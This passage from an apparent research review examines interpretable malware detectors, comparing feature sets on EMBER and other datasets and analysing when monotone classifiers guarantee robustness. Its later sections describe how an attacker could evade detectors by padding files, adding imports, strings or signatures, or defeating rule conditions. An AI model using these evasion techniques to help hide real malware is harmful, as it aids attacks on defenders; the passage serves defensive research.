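The readable general rules, however, come from a separate experiment with 25,000 files and at most 30 inputs, rather than from the most accurate model. Nobody has shown that a network with 1,000 inputs can be summarised in rules as short. When Anthony and colleagues kept all the frequent local rules, the combined rule predicted best but was too complex for a person to follow. Pruning made it readable but somewhat reduced its accuracy and its fidelity, the share of files on which the rule and the network agree.

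### Attributions to readable and unreadable features

Many researchers leave the detector alone and explain its verdicts afterwards. LIME, a common tool for this, slightly changes a file's feature values, watches how the score responds, and fits a simple model to the responses. SHAP divides the score among the features using an idea from game theory. Let *F* be the set of all features and *v*(*S*) the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known. The share of feature *i* is

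*sᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. This is the average change in output when feature *i* becomes known, over every possible order of revealing the features.

Suppose a detector has two features and an average score of 0.5. The score rises to 0.7 given only that a file has a high-entropy section, to 0.6 given only that it has a writable and executable section, and to 0.9 given both. High entropy adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.25. The other feature's share is 0.15, and the two shares add up to the whole rise of 0.4.

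SHAP can calculate a feature's share of a model's score equally well whether or not an analyst can read the feature. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* applies SHAP to a model with all 2,381 EMBER features and adds up the shares within each feature group. For one malicious file, the strings contributed +8.26, the byte histogram +3.32 and the byte-entropy histogram +2.24. The byte histogram's total combines +4.06 from some of its 256 columns and −0.74 from others. An analyst learns little from this except that the file's mix of bytes resembled that of other malware.

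Homola and colleagues applied SHAP to a neural network trained on the ontology's yes-or-no columns. The three most influential were debugging information, whether the file is a library, and high section entropy. A section that is both writable and executable was also among the top 20. The difference for an analyst is easiest to see with two features side by side:

| | One bin of the byte histogram | A writable and executable section |
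|---|---|---|
| What the analyst can confirm | This byte value makes up a certain share of the file | A particular section has both flags |
| Where to look next | Nowhere in particular | The contents of that section and any code that writes to it |
| A malicious explanation | Hard to name | The program unpacks hidden code there and runs it |
| A harmless explanation | Different amounts of text, code, images or padding | A publisher packed the program to protect it or save space |

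Readable features have an advantage that comes from the features themselves, since SHAP is the same for both feature sets. But an attribution only explains the model. If missing debugging information raises a file's score, SHAP will correctly show this, even though missing debugging information is weak evidence of harm.

Explanations produced afterwards can also misrepresent the detector. Homola and colleagues extended Anchor, a tool that looks for conditions sufficient to determine a verdict, to produce general rules. The neural network had an F1 score of 0.91 and a false-positive rate of 7%. The rules extracted from it, used as a detector, had an F1 score of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 12%, so they describe a noticeably worse detector than the one in use. A review in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) notes that an attacker can also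 forge explanations by manipulating the file or the model.

Attributions are still useful to the people who build detectors. *Beyond the Wrapper*, from May 2026, combines an explanation tool with manual analysis of the top features, and concludes that static classifiers often learn signs of packing instead of malicious behaviour. This criticism applies to the readable rules too. High entropy, unusual section names and sections that are both writable and executable are typical of packed files, and harmless software is sometimes packed. An analyst reading a rule made of these features can see why a file looks packed, but still has to find out what is inside.

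Language models can turn attributions into sentences, but the sentences are not always right. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* reports on a small model (1.1 billion parameters) trained to describe SHAP results. One printed explanation lists header feature 655 among those that raised a benign file's score, then describes the same feature as having low entropy, which may indicate clean content. The header columns hold values such as version numbers, not entropies. The evaluation measured how closely the text for 50 files matched reference text and involved no analysts. Today's larger models would probably write better explanations, but they would still have to invent a meaning for a histogram bin if SHAP supplied only a number.

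### Evidence from analysts

Researchers claimed that analysts need readable detectors before anyone had measured whether they do. *The Curious Case of Machine Learning In Malware Detection* (2019) states that analysts always prefer interpretable tools and will not accept detectors whose false alarms they cannot understand, but it cites no study of analysts. Švec and colleagues left user studies to future work. Homola and colleagues have since collected some informal feedback from experts, which was mixed. The experts found rules with learned numerical ranges useful and insightful, such as one describing an executable that can create windows, has very few imports and contains few web addresses. But they also found many of the learned explanations "rather simple" and less insightful than they had hoped. Homola and colleagues suspect that static data are too limited, and they call for wider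 and more rigorous studies.

The best evidence on how analysts choose information supports that suspicion. In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023), 38 experts and 72 novices classified 20 files, 11 of them malicious, in an online game. Players began each file with a blank report and chose which of 15 groups of information to reveal. They lost a point for each group they opened that contained data, so they had a reason to open only what they thought they needed. Experts classified 80% of the files correctly on average and opened about four groups per file.

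Experts mostly chose information about what the program did when it ran. Leaving aside antivirus results, which the machine-learning models in the study did not receive, their top three groups were network activity, processes and file-system changes. The digital signature came fourth, imports seventh, header metadata ninth, sections 12th and resources last of 13. Yet much of the content of the learned rules comes from section names, flags and entropy. The header metadata also included the compile timestamp, but the ontology leaves out timestamps.

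Aonzo and colleagues also trained two models on 21,944 reports. Both relied most on resources, the feature group that experts used least, and one ranked sections second. When the researchers gave retrained models only the groups that the best experts had opened, the models got 3 or 4 of 8 files right in one test and 5 of 13 in another. The experts had classified all of these files correctly. The models had to fill in missing values, which partly explains their low scores, but the result suggests that the features that help a person classify a file can be quite different from those that help a model.

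The game casts doubt on the idea that a feature's place in a malware handbook shows how much a working analyst will value it. It does not show that section features are useless to analysts, because players could see runtime behaviour, which a static detector cannot offer, and the fixed order of the menu may have influenced their choices.

Experts can also learn from features they would not have chosen. In a case study of PDF malware, *SoK* (2022) reports that SHAP highlighted a feature called author_dot, which interested one expert who had never considered it a sign of malware. Selecting features by existing expert opinion would have removed it. The same study warns that feature rankings do not necessarily match what experts know, so a surprising feature could equally be an accident of the data.

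*TraceRAG* (2025) uses a language model to find and describe malicious behaviour in Android apps. Specialists from Google's Android Security Team reviewed its reports on apps flagged as malware. Of 30 responses, 53% called the verdict accurate, 17% called it inaccurate and 30% were unsure. About a third said that all the highlighted code was useful, and another third said that most of it was useful but some was misleading. Because the reports point to particular pieces of code, they give an analyst more to work with than a list of file properties. However, the ratings do not measure whether the reports made anyone faster or more accurate.

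Analysts also need time to read an explanation, however clear it is. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), a paper on security operations centres, argues that an explanation's usefulness depends on who consults it, when and why. An analyst sorting hundreds of alerts may want only a score, while one investigating a single serious incident may want every detail.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) used a controlled comparison to test whether explanations helped fraud analysts review transactions. The model's score made the analysts more efficient and cut the share of cases they escalated by 63%. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, apparently because they gave the analysts more to look at but no new information. The result may not carry over to learned malware rules, because the explanations came from attribution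 methods and fraud review is a different job. But a rule built from signs that every analyst already knows may likewise mostly repeat what the analyst would have noticed anyway.

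## Accuracy comparisons with no attacker present

Leaving features out may make a detector easier to interpret but worse at detecting malware. To measure the effect on detection, researchers have to train the same kind of model on different sets of features. The concept-learning scores don't isolate this effect, because Švec and colleagues changed the learner and the amount of training data along with the features.

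For an accuracy comparison, Švec and colleagues cite Oyama, Miyashita and Kokubo (2019), who looked for combinations of EMBER features that balance accuracy, learning time and data size in *Identifying Useful Features for Malware Detection in the Ember Dataset*. Švec and colleagues report that accuracy was "almost 90%" with more interpretable features and "over 90%" with all of them. The gap could be half a point or several points, because the figures are so loosely rounded. Interpretability was not one of the three goals Oyama and colleagues set out to balance, so the label "more interpretable" appears to be Švec and colleagues' own.

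### EMBER group by group

A later study by Connors and Sarkar (2022), *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files*, gives exact figures. They trained two learners on each of the nine feature groups in version 2 of EMBER alone, on all 36 pairs of groups, and on larger combinations of the five best groups. One learner was LightGBM, the boosted-decision-tree software that EMBER's own classifier uses, and the other was a small neural network. Every test file first appeared after every training file.

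| Feature group | Columns | Accuracy, LightGBM | Accuracy, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections | 255 | 87.6% | 86.5% |
| Byte histogram | 256 | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| Strings | 104 | 86.5% | 88.6% |
| Byte-entropy histogram | 256 | 85.3% | 89.1% |
| Data directories | 30 | 84.7% | 50.5% |
| Imports | 1,280 | 83.0% | 86.6% |
| General information | 10 | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Header | 62 | 81.0% | 73.1% |
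| Exports | 128 | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| All nine | 2,381 | 93.6% | 95.2% |

The features that Švec and colleagues dropped do predict malware. The byte histogram was the best single feature group for the network and the second best for LightGBM. The header group, which contains the linker version, and the general information group, ten numbers that include file size, each reached 81% accuracy alone with LightGBM. LightGBM reached 84.7% with only the data directories, while the network did no better than chance with them, so comparisons of feature sets have to use the same learner.

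The same groups look much less valuable when a model already has others to work with:

| Groups in the model | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Strings, sections and imports | 92.76% | 94.47% |
| The same plus the byte histogram | 93.32% | 94.70% |
| The same plus both histograms | 93.39% | 94.97% |
| All nine | 93.63% | 95.22% |

Leaving out both histograms, the header, the general information, the exports and the data directories lowered LightGBM's score by 0.87 points and the network's by 0.75. The header, general information, exports and data directories together accounted for only about a quarter of a point.

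These groups may still contain a lot of information. If two groups carry the same information, removing either one doesn't lower accuracy, but removing both may lower it substantially. The two histograms come close to this. Removing the byte histogram from a network that used the five best groups raised accuracy by 0.03 points, although it was the best group when used alone. An ablation (a test that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute) therefore measures what a group adds to the others. It can't show that a model has stopped using the property that the missing group described. A model without the linker version may still learn which compiler built a file, if the imports or section names reveal it.

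The three-group model is not an expert's selection either. It has 1,639 columns, 1,280 of which are hashed import names. Most of the string columns count individual printable characters, and only a few cover things like web addresses. So the study shows that a detector can drop the histograms and headers with little loss of accuracy, but the resulting detector is still mostly unreadable.

Anthony and colleagues reached 92.3% on EMBER with yes-or-no columns from the ontology, which is the nearest available figure for a readable vocabulary. That is 1.3 points below LightGBM with all nine groups and 2.9 points below Connors and Sarkar's network. But Anthony and colleagues used a different kind of network, so the gap again combines the effects of the features and the learner.

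### Byte sequences and unfamiliar families

EMBER is one dataset with one feature extractor. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) built their own dataset for *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*. It has 67,000 malicious files, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 benign files. They extracted about 30,000 static features, ran every file in a sandbox for up to five minutes to get dynamic features, and trained random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) on each feature set. In each round, they drew equal numbers of malicious and benign files.

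Static features gave an F1 score of 0.957 and dynamic features 0.926. Using both gave 0.948, slightly worse than static features alone. The dynamic model scored lower than the static model mostly because it missed more malware. It detected 89.2%, against 95.7% for the static model, and many of the sandbox reports were incomplete.

Dambra and colleagues then measured how much each class of static features contributed to the trees' decisions:

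| Static feature class | Features | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|
| Byte n-grams (runs of 4 to 6 bytes) | 13,000 | 51.38% |
| Opcode n-grams (runs of 1 to 3 machine instructions) | 2,500 | 21.08% |
| Strings | 10,402 | 15.27% |
| Sections | 590 | 6.73% |
| Imported functions | 3,732 | 4.17% |
| Headers | 29 | 0.72% |
| File size and entropy | 2 | 0.35% |
| Imported libraries | 131 | 0.28% |

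Byte n-grams dominate, and they are among the hardest features to interpret. Dambra and colleagues consider it a benefit that machine learning can find useful features a person would not have picked.

The low scores for headers and file size are weaker evidence against these features than they appear. The paper describes the scores as averages within each class, but they add up to 100, so they are apparently totals. In that case, file size and whole-file entropy average 0.175% each, about 44 times as much as a typical byte n-gram. The scores also describe one trained model, which Dambra and colleagues did not retrain without the headers or file size, and a feature can score low because other features carry the same information. The most important imports included ordinary C library functions such as malloc and fprintf, which plausibly reflect the compiler more than the program's purpose.

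The static model lost its lead on new families of malware. On 18,000 malicious files from 1,500 families absent from training, it was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the dynamic model and 90.8% for the combined model. Dambra and colleagues explain that static features work like signatures for known samples, while behaviour generalises better. This result favours behavioural information, which the experts in Aonzo and colleagues' game also preferred. The study had no model restricted to readable static features, so it does not show whether they would generalise better than unreadable ones.

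The benign files add another uncertainty. They all came from installing packages from one software repository, Chocolatey, on a Windows 10 machine, whereas the malware came from the scanning service VirusTotal. The classifier can use any difference between the two sources to tell the classes apart, even one unrelated to whether a file is harmful.

### Readable features near the top of a ranking

Readable features do better in recent results from the software company GrammaTech. Sood, Leffel and Lim (2026), in *PE32 Malware Detection Using Features from Static Disassembly*, trained boosted trees on three groups of features. The parsing features are broadly those of EMBER. The disassembly features come from software that recovers a program's machine instructions and their structure. People write the capability rules, and each rule is a labelled feature, such as "contains an embedded PE file".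 The table gives the AUC on EMBER's 2018 files and on VirusTotal files collected since September 2023.

| Features | EMBER 2018 | VirusTotal collection |
|---|---|---|
| Capability rules | 0.918 | 0.897 |
| Disassembly | 0.980 | 0.928 |
| Parsing | 0.990 | 0.937 |
| Parsing and capability rules | 0.992 | 0.929 |
| Disassembly and capability rules | 0.986 | 0.942 |
| Parsing and disassembly | 0.993 | 0.972 |
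| All three | 0.994 | 0.978 |

The capability rules are the easiest feature group to read but were clearly the least accurate when used alone. Their accuracy fell less than that of the other single groups between EMBER and the VirusTotal collection, so their gap to the parsing features shrank from 0.072 to 0.040. Adding them to the parsing features raised accuracy slightly on EMBER and lowered it slightly on the VirusTotal collection.

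Models that combined disassembly and parsing features lost the least performance when the data changed. Models with only disassembly features lost about as much as models with only parsing features, so Sood and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that models without disassembly features lose the most.

Eight of the ten highest-ranked features in their model appear on the slides with an explanation or a telling name:

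- an embedded PE file (first)
- the number of exports (second)
- a path to a file of debugging information (third)
- the number of executable sections (fourth)
- the address at which the program asks to be loaded (fifth)
- the presence of debugging information (sixth)
- the share of the code section that the disassembler could turn into valid instructions (seventh)
- the number of writable sections (ninth)

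An analyst could check any of these, and at least five have close counterparts in the PE Malware Ontology. So predictive and readable features overlap much more here than in Dambra and colleagues' ranking. One reason is that Dambra and colleagues gave their model 13,000 byte n-grams and Sood and colleagues did not.

Some of these readable features don't describe behaviour. Sood and colleagues say that exports, debugging information and the section counts describe how a program was built "rather than what it does". Exports mostly mark a file as a library, and benign software is more likely than malware to keep the path to its debugging file. An expert who rejects linker versions because they only reveal a file's origins should also have doubts about several features on this list.

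### Letting software choose a smaller set

The GrammaTech talk also reports, as do other studies, that a small fraction of the features captures most of the predictive signal. *CAFE-GB*, by Haneef K, Singh and Kumar S D (2026), describes a method for choosing such a subset. The method divides the training data into overlapping chunks of 15,000 files, trains boosted trees on each chunk, adds up each feature's importance across the chunks, and keeps the 100 features with the highest totals. The main Windows test used BODMAS, a set of 134,435 files, each described by the 2,381 EMBER features.

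LightGBM was 99.77% accurate with every feature and 99.72% accurate with 100 features. A random forest was slightly more accurate with 100 features (99.51%) than with all of them (99.39%). These differences are tiny for most purposes, although LightGBM's errors rose by about a fifth, from roughly 62 to 75 in a test set of 26,887 files.

Haneef K and colleagues report that the loss with LightGBM is not statistically significant (p = 0.0625). They compared only five pairs of runs, and the smallest two-sided p-value that a Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give for five pairs is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which occurs when all five differences point the same way. The full set therefore scored higher in all five pairs, but five pairs are too few for this test to reach significance at the usual 5% level.

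The method selects features for their predictive value, so they need not mean anything to an analyst. The paper says that the most influential ones correspond to "behaviorally meaningful malware characteristics", but it renames the features F1 to F2381 and never identifies what each label stands for. The features were also extracted without running the files, so they don't record observed behavior. For a reader, the only advantage of the 100 selected features over the full 2,381 may be that the list is shorter.

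Another approach uses software to select features from material that analysts wrote. *Living off the Analyst* (2024) splits Yara rules, the patterns analysts write to recognise particular malware, into pieces and uses them as features on EMBER. Accuracy levelled off at around 300 of the roughly 19,000 pieces. For any given selection, boosted trees were more accurate than a linear model, so combinations of pieces matter as well as single ones. The paper does not check whether the combinations the trees learned make sense as rules, so analysts might not endorse them even though each piece came from a rule an analyst wrote.

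Haneef K and colleagues split their files at random, which tends to make features tied to one period or one set of tools look more useful than they are. Suppose a gang uses the same Delphi packer for three months, and every file it releases has linker version 2.25. A random split puts some of these files in the training set and others in the test set, so the linker version looks like an excellent feature. If the test set contains only later files, and the gang has changed its packer by then, the same feature may be useless or misleading. A random split can therefore exaggerate how much accuracy a detector loses when an expert removes build details. EMBER's split by date is fairer in this respect. Dambra and colleagues had too few files per family to split by date, so they tested on unfamiliar families instead.

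### Expert knowledge in the encoding

Experts can also contribute by deciding how to present information to a model, without removing any. Qu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences*, using dynamic data. An API call sequence lists the Windows functions that a program calls while running, with the values it passes to them. The task was to sort programs into benign software and six types of malware, training on files from before May 2019 and testing on later ones.

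In the knowledge-based version, the researchers separated function names, file paths, library names, registry keys, web addresses, integers and memory addresses, and encoded each in its own way. In the language-style version, they stripped out the punctuation and treated the whole report as a sequence of words. They gave both versions to the same three types of neural network. The knowledge-based version won with all three:

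| Network | Accuracy, knowledge-based | Accuracy, language-style | F1, knowledge-based | F1, language-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 99.1% | 94.8% | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| LSTM | 98.6% | 93.1% | 0.982 | 0.874 |
| Transformer | 97.8% | 92.5% | 0.970 | 0.858 |

For these results, Qu and colleagues added keylogger samples because the original data contained so few. Without the added samples, the convolutional network's F1 score with the language-style version was 0.775, mainly because it missed nearly all the keyloggers. F1 here is an average over the program types, so failure on one rare type lowers it sharply. Expert encoding seems to help most when examples are scarce.

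This is good evidence that expert knowledge helps, but it gives little reason to drop features. Qu and colleagues deliberately kept memory addresses, which analysts usually ignore because they are hard to interpret and change from run to run. In the knowledge-based version, adding each type of value to the function names improved the results, although strings helped very little. In the language-style version, adding each type made the results worse. The same information helped or hurt depending on how the researchers encoded it, so an ablation can make a useful feature look harmful when the problem is its encoding.

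Qu and colleagues also conclude that the models often rely on handles and memory addresses. Their evidence for the language-style models is weaker than it sounds, because the most influential words include "modulehandle", "functionaddress" and "ordinal", which are field names in the record of a single Windows function, LdrGetProcedureAddress. These words appear whenever a program calls that function, whatever the address is. The models may just have learned that malware looks up functions while running, which an analyst would find reasonable.

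### What a small loss of accuracy can hide

Accuracy depends on the threshold, and the default threshold is often unusable in an antivirus product. Connors and Sarkar's LightGBM model with all nine groups had a precision of 92.4% and detected 95.0% of the malware. Half of the test files were benign, so these figures imply a false-positive rate of 7.8%, far above the usual 1% or 0.1%.

A simple model shows how the 0.87-point loss could change at a stricter threshold. Assume that benign files' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that malicious files' scores follow the same distribution shifted up by *d*. With equal numbers of both, the best threshold is halfway between the two means and gives an accuracy of Φ(*d*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. An accuracy of 93.63% then requires *d* = 3.05, and 92.76% requires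 *d* = 2.92.

If only one false positive is allowed per 1,000 benign files, the threshold rises to 3.09 and the detection rate becomes Φ(*d* − 3.09). This is about 48% with all nine groups and 43% with strings, sections and imports only. The smaller feature set loses less than one point in accuracy, but its detection rate at this threshold is about five points lower, so it would miss roughly 500 more of every 10,000 malicious files.

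The assumption is crude, but it predicts AUCs of 0.984 and 0.980 for the two models, close to the 0.9845 and 0.9809 that Connors and Sarkar report. Real scores may still differ from the assumption at the strict threshold. The loss there could be smaller than five points if the extra errors are mostly malicious files that already scored low, or far larger if they include even a few benign files per thousand with very high scores.

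## When a choice of features can guarantee robustness

The accuracy comparisons assume that nobody alters a malicious file to get it past the detector. Dropping a feature stops an attacker from exploiting it, but the remaining features may be just as easy to exploit. Gimenez and colleagues worked out conditions on both the classifier and the features under which no edit available to the attacker can hide a detected file.

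### Ordering programs by what an attacker can make of them

The argument uses an ordering in which *P* ≤ *P′* means that the attacker's set of transformations, *M*, can turn program *P* into program *P′*. This ordering is a preorder, because every program satisfies *P* ≤ *P* (the attacker can leave it unchanged), and if *P* can become *P′* and *P′* can become *P″*, then *P* can become *P″*. Unlike the ordering of numbers, it leaves many pairs unrelated. For example, no amount of padding turns the Fareit file into Windows Calculator. Two different programs can also each become the other, as when they differ only in a section name and *M* includes renaming sections.

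A classifier *f* with threshold τ is robust against *M* if no such transformation can bring a detected file's score, *f*(φ(*P*)), below τ. The score can still fall. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector can be robust even if an attacker can lower a file's score from 0.9 to 0.6. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, therefore treat a score that never falls as a stronger property than robustness.

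### Features that stay put, and features that only rise

A detector meets the definition if it uses only features that no transformation in *M* can change. Then φ(*P′*) = φ(*P*), so the score stays the same whatever the classifier. This is the only case in which the choice of features is enough by itself, and the argument for dropping easily changed features implicitly relies on it. Gimenez and colleagues dismiss this case for malware because an attacker can alter almost every static feature at least partly.

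Their alternative allows feature values to increase but not decrease. For two feature vectors, *x* ≤ *x′* means that no entry of *x* is larger than the matching entry of *x′*. The feature mapping is monotone if *P* ≤ *P′* implies φ(*P*) ≤ φ(*P′*), and the classifier is monotone if *x* ≤ *x′* implies *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x′*). A monotone mapping and a monotone classifier together make a robust detector (Proposition 1 in the paper).

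To prove this, suppose the detector catches *P*, so that *f*(φ(*P*)) ≥ τ, and the attacker turns *P* into *P′*. Because the mapping is monotone, φ(*P*) ≤ φ(*P′*). Because the classifier is monotone, *f*(φ(*P′*)) ≥ *f*(φ(*P*)) ≥ τ, so the detector catches *P′* too. This holds however many changes the attacker makes and however much they know about the detector.

Good features don't guarantee robustness if the classifier is not monotone. Suppose each feature is 1 if a program imports a particular function and 0 otherwise, so an attacker who only adds imports can only raise the features. A classifier might give +3 for a function that writes into another process's memory and −1 for each of several functions common in office software, with a threshold of 2. A malicious program that imports the first function scores 3, but adding two of the office functions lowers its score to 1, below the threshold.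 Herzog and colleagues trace this attack to Lowd and Meek, who showed more than twenty years ago that spammers could evade filters by adding a few "good words" from legitimate email. A monotone classifier can't have those negative weights, so the added imports would leave the score at 3 or raise it.

### Shares can fall where counts cannot

A monotone classifier doesn't help either if the features can fall. The Fareit file's share of zero bytes is an example. After an attacker adds *n* bytes with other values, it is

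96,506 / (2,261,028 + *n*),

which the attacker can make as small as they like. Adding zeros moves the share the other way. The table shows what happens when the attacker doubles the file by either method, assuming that the added bytes contain no web addresses.

| Measurement | Original file | Doubled with non-zero bytes | Doubled with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zero bytes | 4.3% | 2.1% | 52.1% |
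| Number of zero bytes | 96,506 | 96,506 | 2,357,534 |
| File size in bytes | 2,261,028 | 4,522,056 | 4,522,056 |
| Web addresses | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Flags of the CODE section | Read, execute | Read, execute | Read, execute |

The attacker can increase or decrease the number of zeros, whichever lowers the score, so it doesn't matter whether the classifier treats many or few as suspicious.

Gimenez and colleagues make this point with a different histogram. EMBER's string features include a histogram of the printable characters inside readable strings, which Anderson and Roth define as runs of at least five such characters. An attacker can't easily remove strings, but can reduce any character's share by adding strings made of other characters. Gimenez and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid such features. Averages have the same weakness. The Fareit file's 7,762 strings average 181.6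 characters, and adding another 7,762 strings of five characters each would lower the average to 93.3. The number of web addresses is in the same feature group, but adding strings can't lower it, because EMBER counts how often "http://" or "https://" occurs.

The histogram is fragile because its byte counts are divided by file size. An attacker who adds bytes can only raise the 256 raw counts, so a monotone classifier that used them would be guaranteed to keep flagging any file it had already flagged. It would also be a poor detector, because if it flagged the Fareit file, it would have to flag every file with at least as many bytes of each value, which must include many large installers.

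Entropy, which the PE Malware Ontology keeps, is also an average. Take a section in which all 256 byte values are equally common, so that its entropy is 8.0. Padding it with an equal number of zeros lowers the entropy to about 5.0, well below the ontology's threshold of 7.0, and the "high entropy" mark disappears. Gimenez and colleagues' own hand-picked features include the "total entropy" of a section, presumably its entropy per byte multiplied by its size. If a section has *N* bytes, of which *nᵢ* have value *i*, this total is

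*N* log₂ *N* − Σ *nᵢ* log₂ *nᵢ*.

Adding a byte of value *j* changes the total by roughly log₂(*N*/*nⱼ*), which is never negative because *nⱼ* can't exceed *N*. In the example, the total rises from 8*N* to almost 10*N* bits. But the total is harder to interpret than entropy. An entropy above 7.0 has a familiar meaning to an analyst, whereas the 2.9 million bits in the Fareit file's CODE section mostly reflect that section's size.

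### The converse, and why it is less useful than it looks

Other fragile features can be repaired in a similar way. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to one Windows function with calls to an equivalent one. The attacker can then lower the first function's count, but not the sum of the two counts. The ontology similarly maps three different functions to "enumerate processes", so swapping one for another does not change the features, though Švec and colleagues wanted a standard vocabulary rather than robustness.

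Gimenez and colleagues' Proposition 2 seems to promise a repair for any robust detector. For every robust *f*, they prove, there are functions *g* and *h* such that

*f*(φ(*P*)) = *f*(*h*(*g*(φ(*P*))))

for every program *P*, and the combination of *h* followed by *f* is monotone. In other words, *g* converts the features into new ones, and a monotone classifier on the new features gives exactly the original scores.

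The proof builds *g* from the detector's own scores. In the simplest version, *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*), and *h*(*s*) is any feature vector with score *s*. Then *f*(*h*(*s*)) = *s*, which is monotone in *s*, and *f*(*h*(*g*(*x*))) = *f*(*x*), so each input keeps its original score.

A designer can't use this to find *g* without already having a robust detector. It also gives an analyst nothing to interpret, since the new "feature" is the old score. The decomposition doesn't require robustness. A detector whose score is a file's share of zero bytes has one too, even though padding the file defeats it.

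The proof uses the assumption that *f* is robust only for a further claim, that the new features never decrease when an attacker edits a file. But robustness allows a score to fall as long as it stays above the threshold. The claim does hold if *g* gives the yes-or-no verdict instead of the score, because an attacker can never change a robust detector's verdict from "malicious" to "benign", which makes the verdict monotone. This mostly restates the definition of robustness, so Proposition 2 is better read as motivation. Gimenez and colleagues use it to justify ERDALT, a method that learns a suitable *g* from examples of attacks.

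### Readable, costly to change, and only able to rise

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, had already sorted features by the direction in which an attacker can easily change them. Their features were all yes-or-no, and they dropped those that an attacker can easily switch both on and off. They considered a feature safe if it is easy to switch in only one direction, whichever direction. A trusted publisher's signature, for instance, is easy to strip from a file but hard for a malware author to obtain. A detector can therefore count it in a file's favour without making evasion easy. Most other signs of harmlessness, such as ordinary imports, are easy to add, so a detector must ignore them if its robustness is to be guaranteed.

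Incer and colleagues started with 13 categories of feature from the scanning service VirusTotal, some of them recorded while the program ran. They kept seven in full and one in part. Two of the dropped categories are quite readable. One is the names of mutexes, which are locks that some malware uses to avoid infecting the same machine twice. The other is the network addresses that a program contacts, which its author can change by moving to another server. Yet network activity was among the experts' top choices in the classification game. Incer and colleagues also dropped section entropy because it is too easy to change. They kept imported functions because a program usually needs the functions it imports, so removing one would force the author to find another way to do the same job.

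The next table applies three tests to features that the ontology drops or keeps. "Readable" means an analyst could say why the value matters. "Costly to change" means someone who has the finished program, but not its source code, would struggle to lower the value or remove the mark. The last column assumes an attacker who only adds sections, imports, strings, debugging information, a signature, or padding inside or after existing sections. The entries are judgements based on the arguments above, not measurements.

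| Feature | Ontology | Readable | Costly to change | Only able to rise under additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size | Drops | Barely | Partly; compression shrinks a file | Yes |
| Linker version | Drops | Barely | No; Windows does not use it | Stays the same |
| Timestamp | Drops | Sometimes | No; nothing forces it to be accurate | Stays the same |
| Share of zero bytes | Drops | No | No | No |
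| Number of web addresses | Keeps | Yes | Partly; a program can store them in disguised form | Yes |
| Number of imports | Keeps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Few imports" mark | Keeps | Yes | No | No |
| Action such as "enumerate processes" | Keeps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absence of any signature | Keeps | Yes | No | No |
| Writable and executable section | Keeps | Yes | Yes, if the program rewrites its own code there | Yes |
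| High-entropy section | Keeps | Yes | No | No |
| Non-standard section name | Keeps | Yes | No; Windows accepts any name | Yes |

File size, the standard example of a feature vulnerable to attack, does better in the last column than three of the features that the ontology keeps. A monotone detector could use it safely against additions, but only by treating larger files as more suspicious. The linker version is safe with any classifier if the attacker can only add material, because additions don't change it, but it is worthless against an attacker who can edit the header.

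Whether people can read a feature is also independent of whether its value can only rise. If a designer replaced each function name with an arbitrary number, nobody could read the import columns, but additions to a file would still only raise their values.

The two rows about imports are both based on the import count. Adding imports raises the count but can remove the "few imports" mark, which analysts value as a sign of packing. A monotone detector could use the count only in the opposite sense, with more imports making a file more suspicious. To get the guarantee, the designer would have to stop treating few imports as a sign of packing, which was the reason to keep the feature.

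### Rules that an addition switches off

A learned rule is a simple classifier that flags any file matching its conditions. Conditions such as "some section is both writable and executable" or "at least two sections are executable" stay true when an attacker adds sections, and so do combinations of them joined with "and" or "or". Conditions containing "no", "every", "at most" or "few" can become false. A rule meets the requirements of Proposition 1 if it uses only conditions that additions can't make false, on features that can only rise. An analyst can therefore have a readable rule that is guaranteed to keep flagging a file after an attacker adds to it.

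Some of the learned rules come close. In the 2023 version of the ontology paper, Švec and colleagues print three that PARCEL produced:

- The file has several executable sections and at least two high-entropy sections. This survives new sections, but not padding inside the high-entropy ones.
- The program can read another process's memory and has a section that is both writable and executable. This survives any addition.
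- The file is not a library, can connect to an FTP server and can list registry values. The "not" does little harm here, because added content doesn't make a program into a library, and a library needs another program to load it.

The four rules that a cybersecurity expert endorsed in the work of Anthony and colleagues do worse. Two match only files without debugging information and a third matches only files without a signature, so an attacker can evade these three by adding the missing item. The fourth rule, about a high-entropy section and a writable, executable .text section, has no such condition. The expert remarked that malware usually has no signature, which may well be true of the malware in a training set, but a malware author can still attach one. The neural network behind these rules might still flag the altered file, because a rule summarises only part of what the network does.

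The rule about few imports and few web addresses, which experts singled out as insightful, has the same weakness, since an attacker could defeat it by adding imports or addresses. A rule requiring no web addresses would fail after one was added. The decision-tree rule that looks for the absence of a section named pdata would stop matching if someone added an empty section with that name. SPARCEL's exceptions for benign files create the same problem, because an attacker who can add enough to a file to match an exception can evade the rule regardless of its other conditions.

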